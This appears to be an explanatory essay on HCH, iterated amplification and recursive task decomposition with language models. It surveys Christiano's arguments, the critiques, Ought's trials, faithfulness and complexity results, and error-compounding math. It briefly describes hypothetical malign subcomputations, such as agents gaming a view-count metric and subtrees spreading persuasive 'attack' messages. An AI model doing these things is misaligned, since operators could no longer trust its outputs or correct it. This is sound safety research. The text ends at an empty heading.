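# Recursive task decomposition with language models as a test of HCH

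## HCH and what language models could show about it

HCH is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. A person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, and each copy can get help in the same way. The letters stand for "Humans consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the procedure. Paul Christiano (2018) described HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in January 2016. He offered it as the best way he then had to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

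HCH depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small pieces that each make sense on their own. If the hypothesis holds, a large group of ordinary people, each working briefly, could answer questions far too hard for any one of them. For years researchers could only argue about this or test it with human workers, as the research organization Ought did. Since 2023 programmers have built systems in which one language model splits a task and calls other models to work on the parts. These systems are partial but working versions of the tree that Christiano imagined.

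### The recursion

Christiano's definition starts with a human, Hugh, and a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Let H(q, f) be Hugh's answer to question q when he can ask a device f his own questions. HCH is then a function f such that f(q) = H(q, f) for every q.

That equation can have more than one solution. If Hugh only passes each question on to the machine, the equation becomes f(q) = f(q), which any function satisfies. A commenter on Christiano's post raised a worse case, in which an answer brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when the chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out a bad solution would take work. Another commenter described a Hugh who avoids this problem by answering whatever he can directly, dividing whatever is too complicated, and reporting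 back when he cannot make progress.

A finite version removes the ambiguity. Let f₀(q) be Hugh's answer with no help, and let fₙ(q) = H(q, fₙ₋₁), so a Hugh at level n consults only Hughs at level n − 1. If Hugh always responds the same way to the same situation, each question has exactly one answer at each depth. One reader asked Christiano what such a tree could do with ten levels if each person could ask ten questions and think for one day. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion Hughs and do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if the Hughs could also pass pointers to material without copying it out, though he conceded that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

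*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, distinguishes two forms of HCH. In weak HCH, the copies can only ask, answer and divide questions. In strong HCH, they can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory, which matters for any task that needs accumulated knowledge.

HCH is the ideal behind a training method called iterated amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) counts among the major contenders. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant (amplification), developers train a new, faster assistant to do what that group does (distillation), and the cycle repeats. A CeSIA textbook describes task decomposition as one of the most common ways to do the amplification step, though not a necessary one.

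### One question through three levels

In the language-model version, each person in the tree becomes one call to a model. Suppose a school asks whether 180 pupils and 12 teachers can visit a museum for under $3,000. The call that receives this question is the root of the tree. It starts two sub-calls, one to find the price of buses for 192 people and one to find the price of admission for 180 pupils and 12 teachers.

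The admission call reads the price list ($6 a pupil, teachers free) and returns $1,080. It is a leaf because it starts no calls of its own. The bus call starts two sub-calls, also leaves, to find out that a bus has 45 seats and costs $400 for the day. It then works out that 192 people need five buses and returns $2,000. The root adds the two amounts, gets $3,080 and answers no.

This tree has three levels but a recursion depth of 2, because depth counts only the levels below the root. The handoff is the text and data that a parent passes down. The harness is the program around the model that builds the prompts and routes the answers. Here it also enforces context isolation, meaning that the bus call receives only its own sub-question and the root gets back only "$2,000", not the reasoning behind it.

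Suppose the root tells the bus call about the pupils but not the teachers. Four buses hold exactly 180 people, so the bus call returns $1,600, and the root calculates a total of $2,680 and tells the school it can afford the trip. Every sub-call has answered its question correctly, and none had the information needed to detect the omission.

### Christiano's hope

Christiano hopes that if each step in the tree is well-meant, the whole tree will be too. He calls an agent corrigible when it cooperates with the person on the other end of the conversation, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. In *Universality and security amplification*, he writes that if many copies of him worked on a problem, he would expect each to make an honest effort to help the group and to correct its mistakes. He worries little about chance lapses. If a copy turned destructive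 on one day in a million, a well-arranged group might bring the rate down to one in a billion, because it would very rarely contain two destructive copies at once.

Copying does not help against what he calls an attack, a sequence of messages that reliably makes an agent stop cooperating, because an argument for sabotage that persuades one copy will persuade the others. He proposes decomposition as a defence. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the complexity of the questions that are too simple to divide further. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, and the group always divides larger questions into simpler ones, then no individual needs to face a text complex enough to be an attack. Building groups out of groups should increase the complexity of the simplest attack further each time.

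The argument needs a measure of complexity, and Christiano sketches one. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a well-meaning person, picking questions at random by a mixture of strategies, comes up with question Q, and define k(Q) = −log μ(Q). Half of the time this person picks a random question and then a random sub-question of it. A sub-question Q′ that could come from many parent questions Qᵢ therefore collects probability from all of them. With N sub-questions per parent,

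μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than its actual parent as long as that parent holds at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that could have led to Q′. With 16 sub-questions per parent (N = 16), each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about its parent. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition, since it could have come from thousands of different questions.

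Christiano says this cannot ultimately be the right definition, but he thinks people could check the premise about simple questions. Ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and a little deliberate searching should make each query much more likely to expose an attack. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

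The security argument requires each handoff to reveal little about the parent question, but in the museum trip example the teachers were missed because a handoff revealed too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the same kind of conflict in the programme as a whole in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique on the site of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He writes that Christiano's replies partly answer each objection but seem to make other difficulties worse, and that he can see no single, concrete setting of all the variables at which the scheme works. He grants that an exact imitation of a human would be exactly as trustworthy as the human, but he does not extend this to a system that learns by maximizing a human's approval.

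Christiano accepts that dividing a task among people loses some abilities. The standard example comes from Wei Dai, another writer on alignment. Someone who learned French from many examples can translate a sentence but cannot explain how, and so cannot divide the work among others. A tree in which nobody sees the whole sentence translates worse, and after enough division it may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano is betting that the remaining abilities are still universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily smart, even if they lacked particular skills. Dai doubts that such a limited group would stay safe, because people with a shallow grasp of language often miss its ambiguities, so the group would read its instructions too literally without realizing it.

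The case for universality is that great insights are chains of small ones. Zhu illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Zhu supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that someone 20 points lower always needs 100 years to do what the smarter person does in one. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove it in two billion years. Both suppositions are guesses, and the example assumes one continuous mind. Research on factored cognition has to establish whether a series of short-lived minds could do the same work.

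### Wentworth's objection and the replies

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022, in a piece he described as deliberately uncharitable, that HCH is a bureaucracy and will fail for the reasons bureaucracies fail. The main reason, he thinks, is that interfaces are scarce, meaning ways to divide a problem so that different people can work on the parts. Production lines and competitive markets show that good divisions exist, but people are bad at finding new ones. A safety plan built on decomposition needs a good division for every sub-problem it meets, and a single sub-problem without one can make the whole plan fail.

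As evidence, he says that in his experience a product designer who can also write code does far better than a designer and an engineer who must explain themselves to each other. An engineer who joined the discussion agreed. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they talk until their understandings overlap, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and somebody has to hold both in mind to see it.

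Defenders of HCH answered that the comparison with human offices leaves out features specific to the tree. Copies are easy to add, and a designer can work out an elaborate protocol once for every copy to follow, whereas a company must train each employee. Copies also share the same aims. Wei Dai, himself sceptical of HCH, pointed out that economic theories of why organizations waste effort nearly all assume members with conflicting interests, and that most of the waste disappears from the models without that assumption. Another defender added that HCH doesn't need to be efficient. It could work more like a science than an office, devoting more than 99% of its effort to robustness, with many teams attacking the same question by different routes and criticizing one another.

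Wentworth replied that most people in bureaucracies already mean well, and that he had seen coordination fail in startups of about twenty people who broadly wanted the same thing. He added that prices would be useful even among people with identical goals, because they carry information that is hard to get any other way. He also argued against the appeal to robustness, saying that if the person at the top does not know which questions matter, watching the tree work will not show them that it has missed one. Asking the tree for a list of the missing questions, he argued, only moves the problem down a level. The defender thought this asked too much, since anyone who could list in advance everything the human must get right would hardly need the human.

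Wentworth's last point is the strongest, but it is weaker where someone can check the result. If errors can be detected, as they can in a proof, a tree can try many decompositions, even if most are bad, and keep the one that works. Wentworth himself is more hopeful about mathematics than about real-world problems. The dispute is also mostly about competence. A tree that divides problems badly may give useless answers without pursuing any goal.

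### Malign subcomputations

A separate worry is that a subtree of HCH could be malign, meaning that it contains optimization for something other than answering the question it received. The term is used in a similar sense in a related debate, where *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* applies it to the claim that the universal distribution, an idealized method of prediction, contains adversarial subagents.

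Christiano names two ways in which a group of corrigible agents could fail to be corrigible. The first requires no bad intent. In one call, an agent asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. In the next, an agent asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each step looks harmless, but together they create an optimizer that pursues the written description and no longer defers to the user. In a more everyday example from Zhu, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group, which does not know what the views are for, raises the figure by counting each view three times.

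The other way is selection, in which the patterns of text that spread best through the tree may have little to do with the question. Wentworth describes a copy far down the tree that ignores its task and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. If the argument is catchy, the parent passes it on. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion people, if one in a million lapsed like this, there would be about 1,100 stray messages, and parents would tend to pass on the most persuasive. An attack in Christiano's sense can spread the same way, since an input that corrupts one node can become part of the answer its parent reads. Wentworth thinks that copies of himself would watch for this and would probably cope, but he is not confident, and he is much more pessimistic about most other people.

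Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter dispute a related fear, arguing that advanced imitation learners (systems trained to reproduce observed behaviour) would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments that such learners would, most of which involve a subroutine taking control of the learner from within. If they are right, a single imitated Hugh is safer than many writers suppose. But their argument concerns what happens inside one learner, so it doesn't address Wentworth's catchy message, which spreads between calls.

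According to Zhu, Christiano expects some distortion, and his hope does not depend on avoiding it. If a well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on for 100 layers, the last may well have an extremely distorted idea of what the operator cares about. Christiano wants each layer to preserve caution, a disposition to check with the layer above whenever it is unsure what the operator would approve of. He regards this disposition as simple and self-reinforcing, because a cautious agent wants to learn how it might be going wrong. He acknowledges that it may be hard to teach or less robust than he thinks.

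### Three questions for experiment

Language models make parts of the argument about ideal human copies observable, though they cannot settle it. An experimenter can run the same tree a thousand times, change one handoff, and read every message passed between calls. Such experiments can address three questions in the dispute.

Christiano's layers of caution and Zhu's inflated view count are rival predictions about whether intent is preserved as tasks are broken down. The failure to look for is subgoal drift, in which a subgoal replaces or distorts the top-level goal as work passes between calls or over many steps. An experimenter can state a constraint at the root, such as the twelve teachers, and check whether work several levels down still satisfies it. It also matters whether a sub-call with an incomplete handoff requests more information from its parent or continues without it.

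Error compounding means that the chance of a correct final answer falls as more steps must each be right. Redundancy and checking are supposed to keep errors bounded as answers move up the tree. Experimenters can test this by making trees deeper or wider and seeing whether the error rate at the root levels off or keeps climbing. They can also test the related claim about corrupted nodes by planting a false or persuasive answer at one leaf and tracking how far up it gets.

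Emergent goal pursuit is behaviour in which a whole call tree steadily steers toward an outcome that no prompt or single call was given as its goal. A wrong answer alone does not show this. The estimate for the school trip was wrong because it left out the teachers, but a different mistake could have pushed it the other way. An example of emergent goal pursuit would be a tree that approved the trip whatever the buses cost, finding a new discount or a smaller headcount each time the price rose, although no prompt asked for approval and no single call favoured it when run alone. To show this, an experimenter has to vary the circumstances, read the prompts and test the calls separately.

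## Early trials with human workers and hand-written decompositions

In the first trials, in 2018 and 2019, Ought had volunteers and contractors work on small pieces of a problem, under a time or character limit meant to keep any one person from solving the whole problem. These trials come closest to HCH in form because a human answered at every node of the tree, but the humans were different people with uneven skills rather than copies of one person.

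### Programmers in a relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how, from September to November 2018, 103 programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor, and then handed both to someone new to the problem. The players formed a chain rather than a tree, and each could read everything written so far. The time limit was meant to force decomposition, because anyone who needed ten minutes just to read the problem could only help by doing a sub-task that an earlier player had prepared.

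Players started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem. The relay players spent about 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many chains probably stopped before even a solo programmer would have finished. Ought (2018) noted in a progress update that only 25 of the problems had five or more turns, and that some players could not have solved the problems under any rules. Wentworth cites the relay in his case against HCH, but Goldhaber, who ran it, wrote that he didn't think there was "much to conclude" on the larger scientific question. The choice of problems, the teams and the software could each explain the failures.

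The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but passed a one-line bug along to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same participant did best when a predecessor had left a self-contained job that required no understanding of the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug, however, often required understanding both the problem and the code. Checking was therefore harder to divide than the work in this experiment, which is some evidence against the hope that a tree can be protected from errors by devoting most of its effort to checking.

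### Trees of questions

Ought's web app Mosaic was closer to HCH. A participant saw one node of a tree and could answer its question or break it into sub-questions for others to answer. Late in 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one session the task was reading comprehension from the SAT, a US college admission test, and participants usually had 90 seconds per node.

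The tree took at least one to two hours to answer a question that takes one person five to ten minutes, so the groups solved only a few. Ought called these "exploratory experiments", meant to improve its methods rather than provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Its tentative impression was that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It thought the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and preferred to limit how many characters each node could read and write instead. To save labour, it also introduced "oracles", users with unlimited time and all the background, who directly answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative. A tree with oracles can test whether short-lived workers can handle a difficult branch, but not whether they can do the whole job.

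In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and that producing answers to any interesting question required extremely large trees.

In the new game, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it offered rival answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and another judge with the same reading limit decided which answer to trust.

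These trees also grew. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months, and the judge at the root still had no answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many that players tried were specific to this game's rules, and its own staff also found good ones hard to invent. Ought came to think, like the defenders of HCH, that a few people would have to design the strategies in advance. It did not yet have a protocol that worked, and it said it had not shown the method to be reliable.

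### Judging an argument one step at a time

The next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), was simpler. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The same person built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and quotations, and a second reader added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed, so a true claim would fail if even one step was rejected.

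Ought analysed 2,722 estimates on 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The method classified 65% of claims correctly when judges saw quotations for and against the claim (depth 1), and 69% with a layer of sub-claims between the claim and the quotations (depth 2). These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Choosing cut-offs the same way gave 55% for judges who had no evidence, and other cut-offs reduced the depth-2 figure to 59% or 55%. Ought called the method "brittle" and said the results did not show whether the two depths really differed. Some of the depth-2 judges had also been allowed to read more text.

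The mistakes show more clearly what went wrong. Under one choice of cut-offs, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation was enough to prove it. Ought describes such cases with conditional probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full review, then

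P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only q is right to find the claim plausible. The information that would refute it is spread across perhaps 5,000 characters, and the handoff omits it, just as the school trip handoff omitted the teachers.

Trials like these can show where a competent person fails when given only part of a text or problem, because someone who sees the whole can usually do the task. The arguments stopped at depth 2, and the larger trees were slow or never finished, so the trials cannot show how a deep tree behaves. Iterated amplification also requires a trained model to take the participants' places, which never happened. In a comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive" and that he could find no later report. By then, Ought had turned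 to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models.

### People write the tree and models fill it

Ought had already tried to automate decomposition in 2019. It trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to break up questions such as "Which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" and to look up the parts on Google. The system answered about 30% of such questions correctly. On numerical estimates, such as the number of cells in a frog, its decomposition matched a human's only 15% of the time.

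For Elicit, people took over the job of splitting up tasks. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a developer writes a simple program of model calls and runs it on scientific papers for which the correct answers are known. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks through a record of every call to find the one that failed, then fixes it by splitting it further, giving it more text or changing its prompt. The developer then repeats the process.

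The repaired programs did much better on papers the developers had set aside for testing. Correct descriptions of the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials. Correct answers about whether patients had kept to their treatment rose from 53% to 70%, and correct answers to questions about language-processing research rose from 38% to 69%. The main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, dates from 2022, so these percentages are outdated, but the record of where the errors arose is still useful.

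Many of the errors came from giving the model the wrong paragraph. The original program chose one paragraph of the paper and then asked a model to answer from it. In 51 cases, the program wrongly reported that a paper did not mention whether patients had kept to their treatment, and in all 51 the chosen paragraph did not mention it. When Reppert and colleagues supplied the correct passages by hand, accuracy on this task rose from 53% to 77%. Poor paragraph selection therefore caused about half of the errors, and the rest occurred even when the model had the correct text.

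Passages often became unclear when taken out of context, so the developers added a step that inserted explanations in brackets. This step raised accuracy at identifying a paper's experiments from 55% to 65%, but lowered accuracy on the question about treatment from 61% to 54%. Most of the relevant passages for that question already made sense on their own, and the added explanations introduced noise.

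The program did not always benefit from a decomposition that copied human reasoning, either. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, the developers had the model list the groups of patients, describe each group and say whether any of them had received one. They combined this with a cruder method that asked the model the question about every paragraph and pooled the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but almost all of the gain came from the cruder method, and a keyword search reached 94%. This supports Wentworth's view that people are poor at finding good ways to divide a problem, although it also shows that they can discover which of their divisions work. The developers could do so because they knew the correct answers in advance, but a person who consults HCH on a hard question would not know them.

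### One context or several

The developers of Elicit wrote most of their decompositions by hand. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues showed a model examples and then had it write its own decompositions. They compared three ways of answering questions such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

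In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers, all in one context. Chain-of-thought decomposition also uses one context, but the model has to write its reasoning as sub-questions and answers, such as when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004). Only factored decomposition has context isolation, because each sub-question goes to a separate call without the original question in its context. After the answers come back, the model revises its list of remaining sub-questions, and when it has enough information it answers the original question from the collected results.

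The researchers wanted to know how faithful the written reasoning was, meaning how far it reflected what led the model to its answer. Nobody can observe that directly, so they tested it indirectly. They cut the reasoning short to see whether the model still gave the same answer. They inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell. The model never mentioned the remark in its reasoning, so any fall meant that something unstated had influenced the answer.

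| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Decomposition in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The figures are averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions (1,200 in total) for a single model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They are also out of date as a measure of what models can do. With examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so using separate contexts kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought.

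In return, isolation gave some protection against the user's wrong suggestion, which is a very mild version of what Christiano calls an attack. A separate call doesn't include the suggestion unless the sub-question repeats it. Decomposition in one context did worse than ordinary chain of thought on this test, so the benefit seems to come from the separation rather than the question-and-answer format. The remaining loss of 9.2 points probably came from the calls that divide the question and combine the answers, since both include the original question. Another bias, in which the correct option in every example was "A", hardly affected any of the three methods.

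When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step, the final answer changed about three and a half times as often with separate contexts as with chain of thought. They count this as a good sign because it means that the model relied on its written steps, but it also means that a mistake in one step is more likely to affect the final answer. The test does not count how many of the changed answers were wrong, and the method had no second team working on the same sub-question to catch the error. A tree whose answers depend on its parts needs this redundancy more than a model that partly ignores its own reasoning.

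Some of the lost accuracy may come from poor communication between calls. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then asked it again without adding the missing context. No sub-call made further calls, so the recursion depth was 1 and misunderstandings could not compound across further levels. The researchers had not trained the model specifically to decompose questions, and were unsure whether such training would reduce the loss of accuracy.

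## Formal models of recursion and compounding error

Mathematical models can show how a deep tree behaves, which the trials with people and early models could not, but they rely on simplifying assumptions. Complexity theory describes which problems a tree could solve if every call answered perfectly, and in that case depth adds a great deal of power. Reliability models predict how often the whole tree gets the right answer when each call sometimes fails. In these models, a deeper tree has many more chances to fail.

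### What depth adds when no step fails

A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, its context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a model with two commands for getting round this limit. "Call" pauses the current context and starts an isolated sub-call, and "return" passes the answer back and deletes the sub-call's context. Since a sub-call can make calls of its own, many contexts may be waiting at once, but the model attends only to the latest. If the open contexts have lengths s₁, s₂, …, s_D, then

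global space = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_D, and local space = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_D).

Paused contexts can be kept in ordinary storage, so local space is the scarce resource. The theorems fix local space and vary D, the number of open contexts, including the root. D = 1 therefore means no sub-calls.

The results refer to three standard classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length n of the question (such as n² or n³). PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in an exponential number of steps. Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, and most believe that it is larger than PSPACE too.

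Suppose the context length can be polynomial in the problem size n. A model without sub-calls stays within P, because all its reasoning must fit in one context. Allowing sub-calls to a fixed number of levels raises this to PSPACE and no further. Sub-calls discard their reasoning when they return, so the work can go on far longer, but everything the tree stores at any moment still fits into a fixed number of contexts. A single model that periodically summarizes its notes and deletes the originals is equally powerful. The tree reaches EXPTIME only when its depth can grow with the problem size. Yang and colleagues also prove that no more elaborate harness can exceed this with the same local space, unless its models or tools add computational power of their own.

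In the proof for deep recursion, the tree simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each call answers a question such as "What is in cell p after t steps?" without holding the tape. It uses a sub-call to find where the head was at step t − 1. If the head was somewhere else, the symbol in cell p has not changed, so the call passes on the same question for step t − 1. If the head was at p, the call uses sub-calls to find the machine's state and the symbol under the head, then looks up what the machine wrote. At t = 0, the answer is in the original input. Each call needs room only for the input and the numbers t and p, which are short even for long runs, since 30 binary digits are enough to number a billion steps.

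This tree is too large for anyone to run. Its depth grows in proportion to T, the number of steps in the simulated run, and because the same questions recur in different branches, the bound on the number of calls grows as 4ᵀ. For a run of 100 steps, the bound is about 10⁶⁰. Storing every answer for reuse would cut the work from doubly exponential to exponential in the length of the context, but the basic model doesn't store answers.

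### The same results for idealized HCH

Evan Hubinger had used almost the same construction for HCH in 2020, extending an idea from *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018). Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. They showed that such a judge, watching two AI systems debate with optimal play, can solve any problem in PSPACE, but they called the results "analogies only".

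Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) applied the method to both forms of HCH. In his first proof for weak HCH, each Hugh advances a Turing machine by one step and passes the whole tape to the next Hugh. The tape has to fit inside a question, so this proof reaches only PSPACE. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), reaches EXPTIME by replacing the tape with questions about one cell at one step. Strong HCH, in which messages can contain pointers to text stored elsewhere, reaches every problem a computer can decide, because a Hugh can follow a pointer to the one piece of tape he needs.

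These proofs assume a person who reliably solves every problem in P and a trained model that is optimal for its objective. Yang and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and show that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it. P is also a poor description of what a person can solve, because it includes problems no person could finish, such as multiplying a trillion numbers together.

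The result on fixed depth is probably the most useful one for the dispute about HCH. Christiano's tree of ten levels could finish far sooner than one person with a notebook, because its Hughs work in parallel, but by this measure it could not solve a larger class of problems. The theorem describes how ability scales as problems grow, so it does not rule out a large gain on a particular question.

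The proofs also assume that the whole problem fits in a single context. Yang and colleagues require a context at least as long as the input, and every question in Hubinger's tree begins with the full original problem, so the twelve teachers could not have been lost from it. The theorems therefore show that a tree can divide up a long computation, but they do not show that it can divide up a long text. They do not cover Ought's judges, who never saw a whole review, or the Hughs in Christiano's defence against attacks, who would also work under such a limit.

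Yang and colleagues also trained small models to recurse. One, with three billion parameters, had to determine whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables could satisfy a list of conditions. It guessed a value for one variable, called itself on the simplified puzzle, and tried the other value if that call returned "no". It was trained only on easy and medium puzzles, and was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. Here too, every sub-call was given the root problem.

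A much smaller model learned to reproduce an exact solver's search of 4×4 Go positions. It matched the whole search on 91.8% of ordinary positions and on 38.5% of positions whose searches were about ten times longer than those in training. A model that wrote out each of the longer searches in a single context matched 1.0%. The first model used an average of 316 contexts for each longer search. If calls failed independently, a 99.7% success rate per call would be low enough to produce the drop to 38.5%.

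Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in a sub-call can corrupt the final answer. They argue that a single long context has the same weakness. They also argue that deleting a sub-call's reasoning keeps any confusion in it from spreading to other branches, though this does not help when the sub-call returns a wrong answer.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a task has s steps, each succeeds with probability p, failures are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Then

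P(every step is right) = p × p × … × p = pˢ.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, the probability of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a million steps, it is about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a system would need a per-step error rate below about one in 1.4 million.

In a tree, s is the number of calls that have to be right, and it can grow very quickly with depth. The school trip took five calls, which at 99% accuracy per call gives a 95% chance of a correct answer. If every call starts two others down to a depth of ten, the tree has 2,047 calls, and at the same accuracy the chance of a correct answer is about one in a billion.

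Defenders of HCH expect redundancy to solve this. One way to use it is to put the same question to the model repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. Assume that only one wrong answer competes. The correct answer's lead then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, and the vote ends when the lead reaches k or −k. Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem. Let h(j) be the probability that the correct answer wins from a lead of j. The next vote changes the lead by one, so

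h(j) = p·h(j + 1) + (1 − p)·h(j − 1).

Writing r for (1 − p)/p and rearranging gives

h(j + 1) − h(j) = r·[h(j) − h(j − 1)].

Each extra vote of lead therefore adds r times as much as the one before it. From certain defeat, h(−k) = 0, to certain victory, h(k) = 1, there are 2k of these increments, and a tied vote stands after the first k. So

h(0) = (1 + r + … + rᵏ⁻¹) / (1 + r + … + r²ᵏ⁻¹) = 1 / (1 + rᵏ).

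A step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and the probability that all s steps succeed is that value raised to the power s. For p = 0.99, the probability that a million steps all succeed is about 36% when k = 3 and 99% when k = 4.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that one step fails | Chance that a million steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
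| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes only slightly more than four votes per step. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so a billion steps would need k = 6 for the same reliability. These results hold only if p is above one half. Below that, r is greater than 1 and extra votes make the wrong answer more likely.

### A million moves without an error

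In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built MAKER, a system based on this model. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

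Each call in MAKER proposes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure to follow. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the call moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The call returns the move and the new position. At least three calls vote on every move, and the harness accepts the first answer with a lead of three votes and puts its move and position into the prompt for the next move.

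The harness discards any response that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Length was a sign of confusion. About one in ten responses longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. In one long response, the model found three legal moves where there could be only one, wrote that maybe "the stacks are not as we think", and continued until it was cut off at 2,048 tokens.

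Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by cost. They measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves, calculated the vote lead each would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and multiplied the expected number of votes by the price. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, was the cheapest commercial choice by thousands of dollars. The run took at least 3.1 million calls, and every accepted move was correct. Few moves needed more than three votes, so the first three votes on each move accounted for nearly all of the cost.

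Small steps were essential because votes have to match exactly. If each call made m moves, two responses would agree on the correct answer only if both got all m moves right, and the expected cost would grow roughly as 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would make the run about 23,000 times as expensive. Decomposition helps here by making answers easy to compare, which is separate from making a question easier to think about.

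### What the result depends on

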